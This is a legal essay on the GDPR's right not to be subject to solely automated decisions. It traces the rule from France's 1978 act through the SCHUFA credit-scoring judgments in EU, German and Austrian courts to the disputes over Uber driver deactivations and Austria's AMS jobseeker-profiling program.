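# The right to a human decision in court: whether judges object to who decides, to the process or to the errors

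## The right to a human decision and what an objection to a machine can mean

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to important decisions that a machine makes alone. The GDPR has applied since May 2018, and similar rules date back to a French act of 1978. Lawyers often call this a "right to a human decision", though the text is narrower than that name. People who challenge an automated decision in court often want something other than a human decision-maker.

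The facts of *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, illustrate the difference. A German lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after the private credit agency SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA sells scores, which are numbers computed from data about a person and about similar people to estimate future behaviour such as repaying a loan. OQ asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it cited trade secrecy in refusing to disclose the factors behind the score and their weights. SCHUFA also said that its customers, not SCHUFA itself, made the actual decisions.

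Someone in OQ's position could object to who decided, arguing that a person should have judged her application, however good the software. She could object to the process, arguing that nobody gave her reasons or a chance to answer them. Or she could object to the score's accuracy, arguing that it was wrong because it drew on false entries or because the method misjudges too many people.

Claimants usually raise these complaints together, and a court that finds for the claimant need not say which one persuaded it. One way to separate them is to ask what change would have satisfied the court. If a machine with clean data and fewer errors would have been enough, the objection was about accuracy. If the software could have gone on deciding once OQ had received reasons and a hearing, the objection was about process. The objection was about who decides only if the court would still have insisted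 on a human decision-maker after a correct score, full reasons and a hearing.

The test is hardest to apply when a court orders human review. The court may want the reviewer to catch mistakes or listen to the applicant, or it may think the applicant is owed a person's judgment. The order alone is little evidence of which reason applied, so readers have to look in the court's reasoning for what it expected the reviewer to do. Some rulings rest on none of the three objections. The GDPR requires a legal ground for any use of personal data, and *ADM Case Law under the GDPR* (Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna, 2022) gives the example of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company whose processing was unlawful because it had none. The processing would still have been unlawful with better software, fuller reasons or a human operator.

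### The text of Article 22

The Court of Justice reads the right in paragraph 1 as having three conditions, all of which must hold. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, including profiling, and it must have legal effects for the person or affect them in a similarly significant way. Legal effects change someone's legal status, entitlements or contractual rights. Recital 71 (part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble) gives examples of similarly significant effects: the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

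Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. An automated decision need not involve profiling. Privacy Laws & Business (2025), a legal periodical, repeats the stock example of a speeding fine based purely on a speed camera's evidence. The fine would involve profiling if the authority tracked the driver's habits over time and set the amount accordingly.

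Much of the litigation concerns the word "solely". A decision is solely automated when no person has a real influence on the outcome. European regulators do not count token gestures by staff, as Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna note, so the article still covers a decision when a clerk approves whatever the screen shows. Human involvement is meaningful when the reviewer has the authority, information and time to change the result, and uses them.

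Paragraph 2 allows a machine to decide alone in three exceptional cases. The decision must be necessary for a contract between the person and the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to use the data), be authorised by EU or national law that provides suitable protections, or have the person's explicit consent. The Court treats paragraph 1 as a prohibition in principle, so a controller must meet one of these exceptions even if nobody objects.

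For the contract and consent exceptions, paragraph 3 requires the controller to offer at least human intervention, a chance for people to state their view and a way to contest the decision. Where a statute authorises the automation, the statute must provide the protections. In OQ's case, the Court held that these include the same three, together with sound statistical methods and measures to reduce errors and prevent discrimination. Recital 71 also mentions an explanation of the decision, but paragraph 3 does not. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026) recounts the long scholarly dispute over whether the regulation contains a right to an explanation.

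Paragraph 4 restricts the use of sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnic origin, religion or trade union membership. Decisions under the exceptions may be based on such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and both cases require suitable safeguards.

Article 15(1)(h) matters nearly as much in practice. It lets people ask a controller whether it makes automated decisions about them and obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and likely consequences. The provision refers to Article 22 and grants this right "at least in those cases". Most courts and regulators have concluded that a controller owes the information only for decisions that meet Article 22's conditions. Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna found one important exception, in which an Austrian regulator let a person learn how a company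 had calculated a marketing score.

The text addresses the objections to who decides and to the process more directly than the objection to errors. Paragraph 1 concerns who decides and applies whether or not a refusal is correct. Two of the three safeguards in paragraph 3 concern process, and the third, human intervention, could serve any of the objections. No paragraph requires the outcome to be correct. Accuracy is covered elsewhere, in Article 5, which requires controllers to keep personal data accurate, and in the recital's language on errors. The exceptions also make it harder to read the article purely as a right to a human judge, because a machine may decide if the person consents or a statute allows it.

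### From the French act of 1978 to the GDPR

The rule began in France after a scandal over SAFARI, a government plan to link the state's records on citizens through a single identifier. According to Djeffal (2020), in *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*, the government's 1976 bill barred courts and public bodies from basing a judgement of someone's conduct on automated processing alone. Parliament extended the ban to private decisions and made it stricter for courts.

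The Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), the definitive text of the act, addresses the three objections in separate articles. Article 2, on who decides, bars any court decision that assesses human conduct from resting on an automated profile of the person, and bars similar administrative or private decisions from resting on such a profile alone. Article 3, on process, gives everyone the right to know and contest the information and reasoning used in automated processing when someone relies on the results against them. Article 36, on accuracy, lets people demand the correction or deletion of data that are inaccurate, incomplete, ambiguous or out of date. In a dispute, the body that holds the file usually bears the burden of proof.

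The lawmakers gave their reasons in a 1977 parliamentary report, which Djeffal summarises. They had read about "crime coefficients" in the United States and feared that decisions would lose their "humane character". They also feared a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer". Yet they conceded that human decisions could be fallible, which suggests that the French ban did not depend on people being more accurate than machines.

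The European Commission borrowed the French wording in 1990 when it proposed a data protection directive, a type of EU law that member states must write into their own law. It objected mainly to the process, arguing that decisions based solely on a person's "data shadow" would deprive that person of any influence over powerful institutions. In 1992 it added the worry that software's results look so objective that a human decision-maker may give them too much weight. A rule about solely automated decisions does not cover that case, because a person still makes the decision.

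Article 15 of the 1995 directive covered solely automated decisions that evaluated personal aspects such as creditworthiness or conduct, and allowed exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorised by law. The GDPR added explicit consent as an exception, dropped the requirement that the processing evaluate the person, and made human intervention and the right to contest the decision minimum safeguards. In 2014 the European Parliament proposed covering profiling decisions that were "solely or predominantly" automated, which would have partly addressed the Commission's 1992 concern, but the final text kept only "solely".

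France was the first country to prohibit fully automated decisions, but it now allows some of them. The GDPR let national legislators authorise such decisions, and according to *France* (Lanna, 2026), French law permits them in administration on three conditions: the processing must be fully explained, it must not involve sensitive data, and the controller must keep full control over it.

The EU is also revising the GDPR through a package called the Digital Omnibus, in which the Commission proposed restructuring Article 22. By March 2026 a draft among the member states appeared to have dropped that change, as the digital rights network EDRi reported in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The governments settled their common position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They will next negotiate with the Parliament, as White reported in *EU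 member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, so the wording set out above remains the law.

### How a complaint becomes a ruling

A person who thinks a controller has broken Article 22 can sue it in a national court or complain to a data protection authority, the public regulator that enforces the GDPR in a country or region. Complaining costs less. The authority can investigate, order a controller to change what it does and impose fines. In March 2022, Sweden's authority fined the payments bank Klarna, whose privacy notice listed the types of data behind its automated credit decisions but not the circumstances that would always lead to a refusal. Someone who disagrees with the authority's decision can challenge it in court, and the court may review it in full.

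In October 2018 OQ asked the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse to order SCHUFA to grant her request. The commissioner declined in June 2020, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court was unsure whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision under Article 22, so in October 2021 it paused the case and asked the Court of Justice for a preliminary ruling. In a preliminary ruling, the Court answers a national court's question on EU law, and the national court then decides the case. The Court presumes that such questions are relevant and refuses to answer them only in narrow circumstances, for example where the problem is hypothetical. It takes the facts as the national court has found them.

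In December 2023, more than five years after the complaint, the Court answered that a score can be a decision where a lender draws strongly on it. The Court did not rule on whether OQ's data were false or whether she should have received the loan.

### How many cases there are

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR* (2022), a review by a privacy think tank, drew on more than 70 cases and documents from 18 countries of the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and the EU's data protection supervisor. Only 19 were court rulings. The rest were enforcement decisions, opinions and general guidance from regulators, so not every item was an actual dispute.

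The disputes in that review arose in many settings. Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola brought cases in the Netherlands, and the Italian regulator acted against the food delivery firms Deliveroo and Foodinho over how they managed riders. Other disputes involved public bodies, including an Austrian system that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work and a Dutch one that screened applications for gun licences. A Portuguese case concerned software that monitored university students during online exams. Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna, who wrote the review, concluded that the threshold for a solely automated decision was high but that courts and regulators had often found it met. Their conclusion covers only published decisions, and nobody knows how many automated decisions went unchallenged.

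Newer surveys add cases, but mostly in the same fields. Mike covers credit, the management of workers and public services, including decisions on the Spanish bank Caixabank and the dating app Grindr. Mike also draws on a 2024 survey by Metikoš and Ausloos of rulings on the right to an explanation, which found national courts divided over whether Article 15(1)(h) applies outside Article 22. In October 2025 Privacy Laws & Business counted only two Court of Justice rulings that dealt directly with automated decisions under the GDPR, both about credit scores. Two more references were pending, one about automatically generated phone bills in Bulgaria and one about the software that assigns cases to judges in Poland.

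### Judgments as evidence of what people object to

Most courts tie the right to meaningful information to Article 22, so a claimant who only wants reasons has a motive to argue that no human decided. In OQ's case, the claimant had asked for access and erasure, which are demands about process and accuracy, and it was the Wiesbaden court that set out the Article 22 question. One of its reasons was that if the score did not count as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to supply the extra information, and the lender could not supply it because it did not have it. The argument about who decided was therefore partly a way to obtain reasons.

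Courts also answer only the questions they have to. The Wiesbaden court asked a second question, on whether Germany could set its own conditions for scoring, but only in case the answer to the first was no. The answer was yes, so the Court did not address the second question. A judgment that mentions only one objection is therefore weak evidence that the claimant had no others.

Many disputes never produce a judgment because the company settles or gives way. SCHUFA told the Court that it had already erased the score at issue and given OQ enough information, and argued that the questions no longer mattered to her case. The Court considered them anyway, but there would have been no ruling if OQ had accepted the erasure and withdrawn. Complaints about accuracy are probably the easiest to settle, since correcting an entry is cheaper than rebuilding a decision process, so published rulings may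 understate how common these complaints are.

The people in these cases have also nearly all lost something, such as a loan, a job or an account. An applicant whom a machine approves has little reason to sue, even if she dislikes how the decision was made. If some people object to automated judgement whatever the result, courts will mostly hear from those who were also turned down, and their objection will be mixed with a grievance about the outcome.

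## When a computed score counts as a decision

SCHUFA's main defence in OQ's case was that it only calculated a score and passed it to the lender, which decided whether to lend. By that argument, Article 22 covered neither company, because SCHUFA's automated calculation was not a decision and the lender's refusal was not necessarily automated.

The Hessian commissioner had rejected OQ's complaint on a different ground, finding that SCHUFA had not been shown to have broken section 31 of the German Federal Data Protection Act, which sets conditions for using scores in contracts. The Wiesbaden court, hearing her appeal, thought SCHUFA's defence ignored how lending works, because the score normally determines whether and how a lender will contract with someone.

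### From a number to a decision

The GDPR does not define "decision". The Court of Justice of the European Union inferred that the term covers more than acts with legal effects, because Article 22(1) also mentions acts that affect someone in a similarly significant way. Recital 71 adds that a decision "may include a measure". The Court concluded that the term is broad enough to include a calculated probability that a person will repay.

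The Court dealt with the word "solely" in one sentence. All sides agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, and the Court treated that as enough to meet the condition. It looked only at how SCHUFA produced the score, so a loan officer's involvement at the bank doesn't affect whether the condition is met, although most readers would expect "solely" to be about that involvement.

The loan officer's role matters for whether the score has a legal or similarly significant effect. Here the Court relied on two points that it had not examined itself. In its question, the Wiesbaden court assumed a lender who "draws strongly" on the score, and it had found that a low score leads a bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases. On that basis the Court concluded that the score played a "determining role", and so calculating it was already a decision. That conclusion depends on lenders behaving as the Wiesbaden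 court described, and the Court gave no method for finding out whether a particular lender does.

The Court then argued from the purpose of Article 22. If only the bank's act could be a decision and scoring merely prepared it, SCHUFA would escape every duty in the article, however closely banks followed its scores. The Court also accepted the Wiesbaden court's point that OQ would then have nobody to ask for the logic behind her score. It found that this reading would create a risk of circumvention and a gap in legal protection.

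A court could have closed this gap in other ways. Article 15(1)(h) grants access to the logic "at least" where Article 22 applies, which leaves room to require SCHUFA to explain its score even if the score is not a decision. A court could also have expected banks to obtain the explanation from the agency whose scores they buy. The Court's solution goes further than the access problem required, because it applies Article 22's ban and exceptions as well as the duty to inform.

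### One score, two banks

Invented figures can illustrate the Court's condition. Suppose 1,000 people apply to each of two banks, and 200 at each have a score below 90, meaning SCHUFA puts their chance of paying at less than 90 per cent. Bank A refuses 196 of the 200 and 40 of the other 800. Bank B also looks at payslips, collateral and its own history with the customer, and refuses 110 of the 200 and 80 of the other 800.

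| | Refused, score below 90 | Refused, score 90 or above |
|---|---|---|
| Bank A | 196 of 200 (98%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |
| Bank B | 110 of 200 (55%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |

Bank A fits the finding from Wiesbaden. At Bank B, a low score is clearly associated with refusal, yet 90 people with low scores got loans.

Suppose SCHUFA runs the same calculation on an applicant's data for both banks, sends each a score of 88, and both refuse the loan. The calculation was a decision under Article 22 in Bank A's case but probably not in Bank B's, because a person there weighed the score against other things and could have lent anyway.

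The difference determines what SCHUFA and each bank owe her. In Bank A's case, SCHUFA must bring its scoring under one of the exceptions in paragraph 2, provide the safeguards and explain the logic of the score if she asks. The Court left open the possibility that Bank A owes her the same for its own refusal, if its software issues refusals without anyone looking at them. In Bank B's case, SCHUFA must still have a legal ground for its processing, keep her data accurate and give her a copy, but it need not explain how it weighted the data. Bank B owes her nothing under Article 22.

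SCHUFA cannot see any of this. Bank A's managers chose the cut-off of 90, and if they had chosen 85, the applicant would have got her loan. One could fairly say that those managers made the decision and that SCHUFA's software only determined whether she met their cut-off. The Court put the duties on SCHUFA, which holds the information, rather than on the bank, which set the rule.

Moving the decision to SCHUFA also changes which exceptions are available. A bank can argue that automation is necessary for its contract with the customer, but SCHUFA has no such contract, as the Bayreuth regional court pointed out in *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025). Unless SCHUFA collects explicit consent, it needs a statute that authorises scoring. The only candidate in 2023 was section 31, and the Wiesbaden court doubted that it was sufficient because it regulates the use of scores,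 not their calculation. The Court of Justice left that question to the Wiesbaden court but warned that if section 31 did not validly authorise scoring, SCHUFA would automatically be in breach of the ban. It added that a national statute may not fix in advance the balance between the company's interests and the individual's. The Bayreuth court later held that section 31 provides no authorisation.

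The German legislature's answer is a new section 37a of the same act. A first draft lapsed when the parliament's term ended. A later draft was part of the law implementing an EU directive on consumer credit. In February, Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry's association, complained that this draft still failed to create legal certainty, and objected especially to its ban on using address data, which had no exceptions. The draft was stricter on this point than section 31, which had allowed such data as long as the score did not rest on them alone and the agency gave notice. According to *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (Hubrig, 2026), a commentary on the German case law, the new provision was due to take effect on 20 November 2026.

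### What is left of the objection about who decides

Since the Court reads Article 22 as a ban in principle, even an accurate and fully explained score would be unlawful unless an exception applied. To that extent, the judgment supports the objection about who decides. But the Court gave other reasons for the ban. It said that the article protects people against the "particular risks" of automated processing and, following recital 71, named the risks of discrimination and error. Its argument about the gap in protection concerned access to information. It did not say that OQ was entitled to have a person form a view of her.

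A statute that authorises automated decisions must include human intervention among its safeguards. That alone does not show that the Court valued human judgement for its own sake, because under such a statute the machine still scores everyone and a person intervenes only for those who ask.

It is also unclear what a reviewer at a credit agency would do. LG Bayreuth found that SCHUFA had no procedure for human intervention in the calculation, although people could have individual entries corrected or deleted. Someone at SCHUFA could change a score of 88 to 93, but the loan would still depend on what the bank does with the score, and the new score would no longer be the result of the statistical method that the bank pays for.

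The objection to who decides survives in the test for when Article 22 applies. In *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring* (2025), the higher regional court in Munich (OLG München) described the test as whether the person taking the decision still has a choice or exercises discretion, or whether considerations besides the score influence the result. Courts apply this test to determine whether the applicant gets the article's protections, most of which concern reasons, contestation and errors.

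An applicant refused by Bank B had a person consider her case, which meets the objection about who decides, but she loses the right to learn how SCHUFA arrived at 88, even if the 88 weighed against her. An applicant refused by Bank A can demand an explanation, although no person considered her case. The awkward result is that applicants who mainly want reasons are better off with Bank A, which uses less judgement.

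Claimants have explicitly asked German courts for a human decision. A woman who sued in Bayreuth wanted one order that SCHUFA stop producing her scores by automated processing alone, and another that it send lenders only scores that were not solely automated. The court held both requests inadmissible. It reasoned that the lawfulness of automated scoring depends on the individual case, so a general order would only move the dispute to the enforcement stage. Instead, it ordered SCHUFA to give her information and pay €3,000 in damages. A claimant in Munich asked for the same two orders, and the court there found the requests unfounded because Article 22 does not forbid calculating scores as such.

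The damages come closest to recognising a harm in the automation itself. The woman told the Bayreuth judges that she felt like an outcast, unable to borrow, overdraw her account or buy in instalments. The published summary of the judgment links the award to a feeling of powerlessness, caused by processing that was not transparent and offered no means of control. Human review of the scores might have relieved that feeling, but so might a clear explanation and a way to object.

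### Proving that a lender relied on the score

Because the Court of Justice had made the outcome depend on how the lender used the score, national courts had to settle who must prove what the lender did. Applicants seldom know why a bank refused them. SCHUFA knows what score it sent, but only the bank knows how it used that score, and the bank is usually not a party to the case.

The woman in Bayreuth had repeatedly applied for consumer loans between December 2022 and October 2023, mostly for €2,500 to €3,000, and banks kept refusing her, usually without giving a reason. SCHUFA argued that she had to show, for each refusal, that the score had been decisive. It added that its contracts forbade its customers to process the score further by automated means.

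The judges set up a rebuttable presumption in her favour. Lenders pay for SCHUFA's services and it is central to the credit industry, so the judges inferred that lenders rely heavily on its scores. That inference is weak on its own, because Bank B pays for scores too. The court's stronger argument was that in high-volume, largely automated business, it would be very unusual for a lender to review a case individually after a bad SCHUFA report. It accepted that matters may be different for large loans, where even a good report tends to be one criterion among several.

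The claimant still had to show that a particular company had turned down a particular deal. The judges went through the list of scores that SCHUFA had sent out, and for each entry she told them what she had applied for. She dropped some entries herself. SCHUFA replied only that it had no knowledge of these events, which the court found inadequate because SCHUFA could have asked its own customers. SCHUFA had also offered no evidence that its customers decide without relying on the scores.

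The unusually specific order that followed required SCHUFA to state, for each score at issue, which of her data it had used and what the score would have been without each item. If removing similar items one at a time made no difference, SCHUFA had to give the score without the whole group. A borrower could see from such an answer which entry lowered her score most.

#### Munich, Bamberg and Vienna ask for a concrete case

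The Munich judges took a stricter view on 14 July 2025, as two other panels of the same court had done in parallel cases that February. They gave notice that they intended to dismiss the appeal of a man who wanted SCHUFA to stop scoring him automatically. He had not named any contract that had failed because of a score. In the court's view, he had to show that the credit decisions about him depended heavily on the score, a question the Court of Justice had left to national courts in each case.

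Three of the Munich judges' arguments concern how likely lenders are to rely on the score. German law obliges lenders to consider income, assets and security as well as scores, so the judges doubted that the score is decisive even in most cases. SCHUFA's reports also include the underlying facts, and this man's report contained past payment failures that he did not dispute. A bank could well have refused him because of those failures, whatever his score. The judges also thought that a score matters most when a lender has no concrete information about how someone pays, which was not his situation.

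The second of these arguments uses a different standard from the Court of Justice's judgment. A bank may draw strongly on a score even though other facts would have led it to the same refusal. Some of the 196 people with low scores at Bank A would have failed on income anyway, but the bank still decided their cases on the score, because nobody looked further. If claimants had to prove that they would otherwise have got the loan, those with a poor record would seldom succeed, though they have the most reason to ask how heavily the record counts.

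The Bayreuth and Munich rulings differ partly because the claimants wanted different things. The man asked for a general prohibition, while the woman had a list of refusals and asked for explanations. Neither obtained a general ruling against scoring. The courts also treated contracts between SCHUFA and its customers differently. The Munich judges suggested that SCHUFA could avoid Article 22 by having lenders promise to take other factors into account. SCHUFA had pointed to a roughly similar term in Bayreuth, but it did not help because the court wanted to know what lenders actually do.

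The appeal court for the Bayreuth region went further than Munich in January 2026. According to the published summary of OLG Bamberg's *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts* (2026), a claimant can demand scores that are not purely automated only if the automated decision takes legal effect directly, without a third party intervening on its own responsibility. That is hard to reconcile with the SCHUFA judgment, because a bank always intervenes between the agency and the applicant, and the Court of Justice extended Article 22 specifically to such three-party cases.

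Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, also insists on a concrete decision. In a case it decided on 11 June 2026, a mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in April 2019 to judge whether it could let him pay by invoice or in instalments. Two years later, he asked the credit agency for information. The lower court found that a poor score could lead the retailer's system to refuse those payment methods automatically, and it ordered the agency to explain itself. The agency objected that, on this view, it would be enough for it to have "somehow, somewhere, sometime perhaps" contributed to an automated decision.

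The Verwaltungsgerichtshof agreed with the agency and annulled the judgment. The lower court had established what the retailer's system could do, but not what happened to this man or how it affected him. The possibility that someone relied on a score does not alone create a right to an explanation. The judges had taken the same position in December 2025, so it is settled in Austria. The position also matters for regulators such as the Austrian data protection authority, which issued an order against the credit agency KSV1870 in 2025. In such a case, a right to information now depends on a finding that a particular decision about the complainant was based on the score.

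#### The German Federal Court of Justice

Germany's highest civil court dealt with the question on 21 October 2026, in four cases against SCHUFA. The lawyer Clemens Pfitzer (2026) describes the leading case in *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score*. In October 2023, SCHUFA sent a man a letter listing all the scores it had sent out about him in the previous twelve months. The stated probability that he would meet his obligations ranged from 2.13 to 22.43 per cent for enquiries by the same bank, and the letter did not explain the variation. The regional court in Chemnitz dismissed his request for an explanation. On appeal, the court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to tell him how it weighted the most influential criteria and how meaningful the score was, but did not require it to reveal the algorithm.

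The Federal Court set aside the parts of the Dresden judgment that went against SCHUFA and sent the case back. It agreed that SCHUFA's calculation was a decision and solely automated. The Dresden judges had thought it irrelevant whether the score had harmed the man, but the Federal Court held that he had a claim only if a third party had relied heavily on the score when deciding about a contract with him. SCHUFA maintained that it calculates one of the figures in the letter, the "base score" of 20.22 per cent, only for the person's own information. If that is true, no lender can have relied on that figure and the man has no claim to an explanation of it. The Munich judges had said the same.

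So far the ruling favours SCHUFA, and Hesse (2026) noted in *SCHUFA vor Gericht* on the day of the ruling that the company does not have to supply anything further for now. But the Federal Court sided with consumers on the question of proof. The claimant still bears the burden, but only has to show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that this company, or an affiliate, made an adverse decision about a contract at around the same time. A court will then presume that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA casts doubt on that. The judges based the rule on the EU principle of effectiveness, under which people must be able to enforce their EU rights in practice. Without the rule, the claim would fail because the information is split among three parties and none of them has all of it.

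Pfitzer lists six appeal courts, including Munich, whose stricter standards the Federal Court expressly rejected. The Federal Court also held that a lender's duty under banking law to check creditworthiness itself does not show how much weight the score has in practice. The same reasoning could apply to a clause in SCHUFA's contracts, so the solution suggested in Munich looks unpromising unless lenders also change what they do.

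At first, this rule treats the two banks in the example alike. The presumption applies once the applicant shows that SCHUFA sent Bank B a score of 88 and that Bank B refused her the same week. SCHUFA must then obtain evidence from Bank B, perhaps the loan officer's notes or the fact that 90 of 200 people with low scores received loans. If Bank B will not cooperate, SCHUFA will probably lose and have to provide the explanation, even though a person did decide. The Federal Court's rule therefore allows some wrong findings about who decided so that people with a good claim to reasons can get them. That seems the right way to distribute the errors, since SCHUFA has contracts with its customers and the applicant often has only a refusal letter.

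The ruling also separates the complaints in two ways. The right to an explanation applies whether or not the automated decision was lawful, so a claimant can obtain reasons without any court ruling on whether a person should have decided. The GDPR gives no right to learn how meaningful or scientifically robust a score is, so a claimant who suspects that the whole model predicts badly cannot use the right of access to find out.

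If the claim exists, SCHUFA's 2023 letter did not explain enough. The Federal Court followed the Court of Justice's 2025 judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on how much a controller must explain, and held that a list of data types graded from "++" to "–" is not enough. SCHUFA would have to explain how it arrives at the grades and how it weights the data types against each other, and address obvious puzzles such as widely differing scores.

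Hubrig calls the new rule of proof a "lightning and thunder rule" because the law connects a refusal to the score that came before it. She objects that people who have not yet been refused cannot ask how SCHUFA weights their data. In her view, this turns a right to control one's own data into a means of limiting damage afterwards. The criticism has force, since someone about to apply for a mortgage could make good use of an explanation but has no adverse decision to show. However, it applies to the link between Article 15(1)(h) and Article 22, which the German judges did not invent.

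### Effects that fall short of a refused loan

In most of these cases, the courts assume that the effect, once the claimant proves it, is serious enough. For loans it usually is, because recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of online credit as an example. Smaller disadvantages are harder to judge. The Munich judges remarked that a mail-order company will hardly ever refuse to sell to a customer with a bad report, and will at most insist on payment in advance. On their reasoning, the company then withholds only a favour, such as payment by instalments, to which nobody has a right. But nobody has a right to a loan either, so the same reasoning would exclude loan refusals. In the Austrian case, which also concerned payment by invoice or instalments, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof did not need to decide whether losing that option would have been significant.

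A case against the social network X raised the question outside credit. In 2023 X restricted the visibility of Dutch researcher Danny Mekić's account after its automated system flagged a post about the EU's plans to combat child sexual abuse material. He could still post, but other users had trouble finding him through search. X later lifted the restriction. He lost no contract and no money he could easily quantify.

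In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court nevertheless held that Article 22 applied and that X owed him information on how the restriction had come about. The court gave weight to his use of the account for work. Reduced visibility matters more to someone who depends on a platform to reach colleagues, journalists or politicians than to someone who mainly reads it.

When the significance of an automated measure depends on the person affected, the same measure can be a decision under Article 22 for one user but not for another. A platform that restricts accounts automatically would therefore have to know how each owner earns a living. SCHUFA has a similar difficulty with its customers' cut-offs, but it could ask its customers about them.

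## When a person's involvement makes the decision human

In the credit cases, one company ran the software and another dealt with the applicant. Many organisations do both. Their software flags or sorts people, their staff confirm or change the result, and when someone objects, the organisation answers that a member of staff decided. Because of the word "solely" in Article 22, the dispute is then about what that member of staff contributed.

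Courts reached opposite conclusions on this point in two long disputes. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's reviewers had added almost nothing to its software's output. In 2025 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that the advisers who used a program for sorting jobseekers made the decisions themselves. Each ruling overturned an earlier finding to the contrary.

### Uber's fraud reviewers

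Uber stops drivers from working by deactivating their accounts. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the deactivation case, the drivers received a notice that they had broken Uber's terms by committing fraud. They had no personal contact with anyone about it and lost a significant part of their income.

A group of drivers won the first ruling by default because Uber did not appear. The Amsterdam District Court declared that Uber's decisions about the alleged fraud, the ending of the contracts and the deactivations were solely automated. Zwenneblog (2022), the blog of a Leiden law professor, dates the judgment to 24 February 2021. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) gives 14 April and reports that Uber had to restore the accounts within a week and pay €3,536.89 in costs. When a defendant does not appear,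 a Dutch civil court grants the claims unless they seem unlawful or unfounded. The ruling is therefore weak evidence of what counts as human involvement, since nobody had described any review to the judges.

On 11 March 2021 the same court ruled on claims that Uber did contest. Uber said that its software only produced signals of possible fraud, which a specialised risk team then investigated, and that it deactivated an account only if two of the team's employees agreed. The judges accepted that this was human involvement and rejected the drivers' argument under Article 22. They found one fully automated step, a temporary block on the account during the investigation, but thought its effect too slight for Article 22 to apply.

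On 4 April 2023 the Court of Appeal held that Uber had not shown that its staff's involvement was real. Uber had not explained what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers. *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), a summary by the EU agency Eurofound, reports that the court found the reviews were "only a symbolic act".

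Uber's rule that two employees must agree was a strong safeguard if each of them looked at the evidence independently. If both saw the same flag on the same screen and neither knew how the software had produced it, the second approval added little. The court could not tell which had happened, and it held the uncertainty against Uber.

The drivers had asked for information, so the court ordered Uber to explain how the decisions had been made. Uber could not rely on trade secrets to withhold what the explanation required. The court did not order Uber to restore the accounts or to have somebody decide again, and it did not rule on whether the drivers had committed fraud.

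Uber's explanation did not satisfy the order. In October 2023 the District Court ruled that Uber owed two drivers, one from the United Kingdom and one from Portugal, €584,000 in penalty payments, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay. The whole sum was for failing to give the required reasons, not for letting software decide. The drivers' union ADCU reports in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* that the judge raised the question of whether Uber was deliberately withholding information to protect its business interests.

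The Court of Appeal decided two related cases on the same day. One concerned how Uber matches drivers with passengers and sets prices in advance, according to the data access entry in WageIndicator's *April 2023*. In the other, drivers for Ola, a rival ride-hailing company, wanted to know about a "fraud probability score", an earnings profile and the allocation of journeys, according to the Ola entry in *April 2023*. Such software produces results far too quickly for anyone to review each one, so the argument was mostly about whether the effects on drivers were significant. The court largely sided with the drivers on this as well.

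The foundation WIE International is now challenging the same systems in a collective action. According to Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, it claims that Uber breaks Article 22 by setting each driver's fare and allocating each ride without human intervention, and that no exception applies. The action goes further than the 2023 cases, in which drivers used Article 22 mainly to obtain an explanation. If the foundation wins, Uber could not remedy the breach just by giving drivers a better explanation.

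### The Austrian program for sorting jobseekers

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, began developing a program in 2016 called AMAS, short for the German for "labour market opportunities assistance system". It estimated the probability that a jobseeker would be in work for a certain number of days within a certain period. The judgment of the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, Austria's highest administrative court, in *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023) lists the data: age group, gender, nationality group, education, health impairments, care duties, occupation, previous career, the regional labour market and the length of the person's case with the AMS. The program did not take motivation, addiction, debts or housing into account.

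The result placed each person in one of three groups. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, a trade press report, describes how the AMS treated each group. It concentrated on finding jobs quickly for people with high chances and gave people with medium chances intensive support from the full range of services. People with low chances could use 90 to 95 per cent of the support measures but not the expensive specialised training. The restriction might have changed nothing for most people in the low group, but it would have mattered a great deal to someone whose best hope was one of those courses.

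The estimate was meant as a starting point for advisers, who had to discuss it with the jobseeker, decide on a support strategy and record in the support agreement any disagreement about the person's chances. After a pilot that began in late 2018, the AMS planned to make the program compulsory for its advisers from 1 January 2021.

#### The ban and the first appeal

The Austrian data protection authority opened an investigation on its own initiative in March 2020. On 16 August 2020 it banned the processing from January 2021 unless the AMS had found a suitable legal basis by then. The date of the ban comes from the judgment, but *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, on the news site VOL.AT, gives 19 August.

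The authority's main ground was that no statute specifically allowed this profiling. It also thought that the program made solely automated decisions. It conceded that internal guidelines left the final decision to the advisers. But in its view the guidelines did not bind the AMS and nobody outside could review compliance, so some decisions might still rest on the profile alone.

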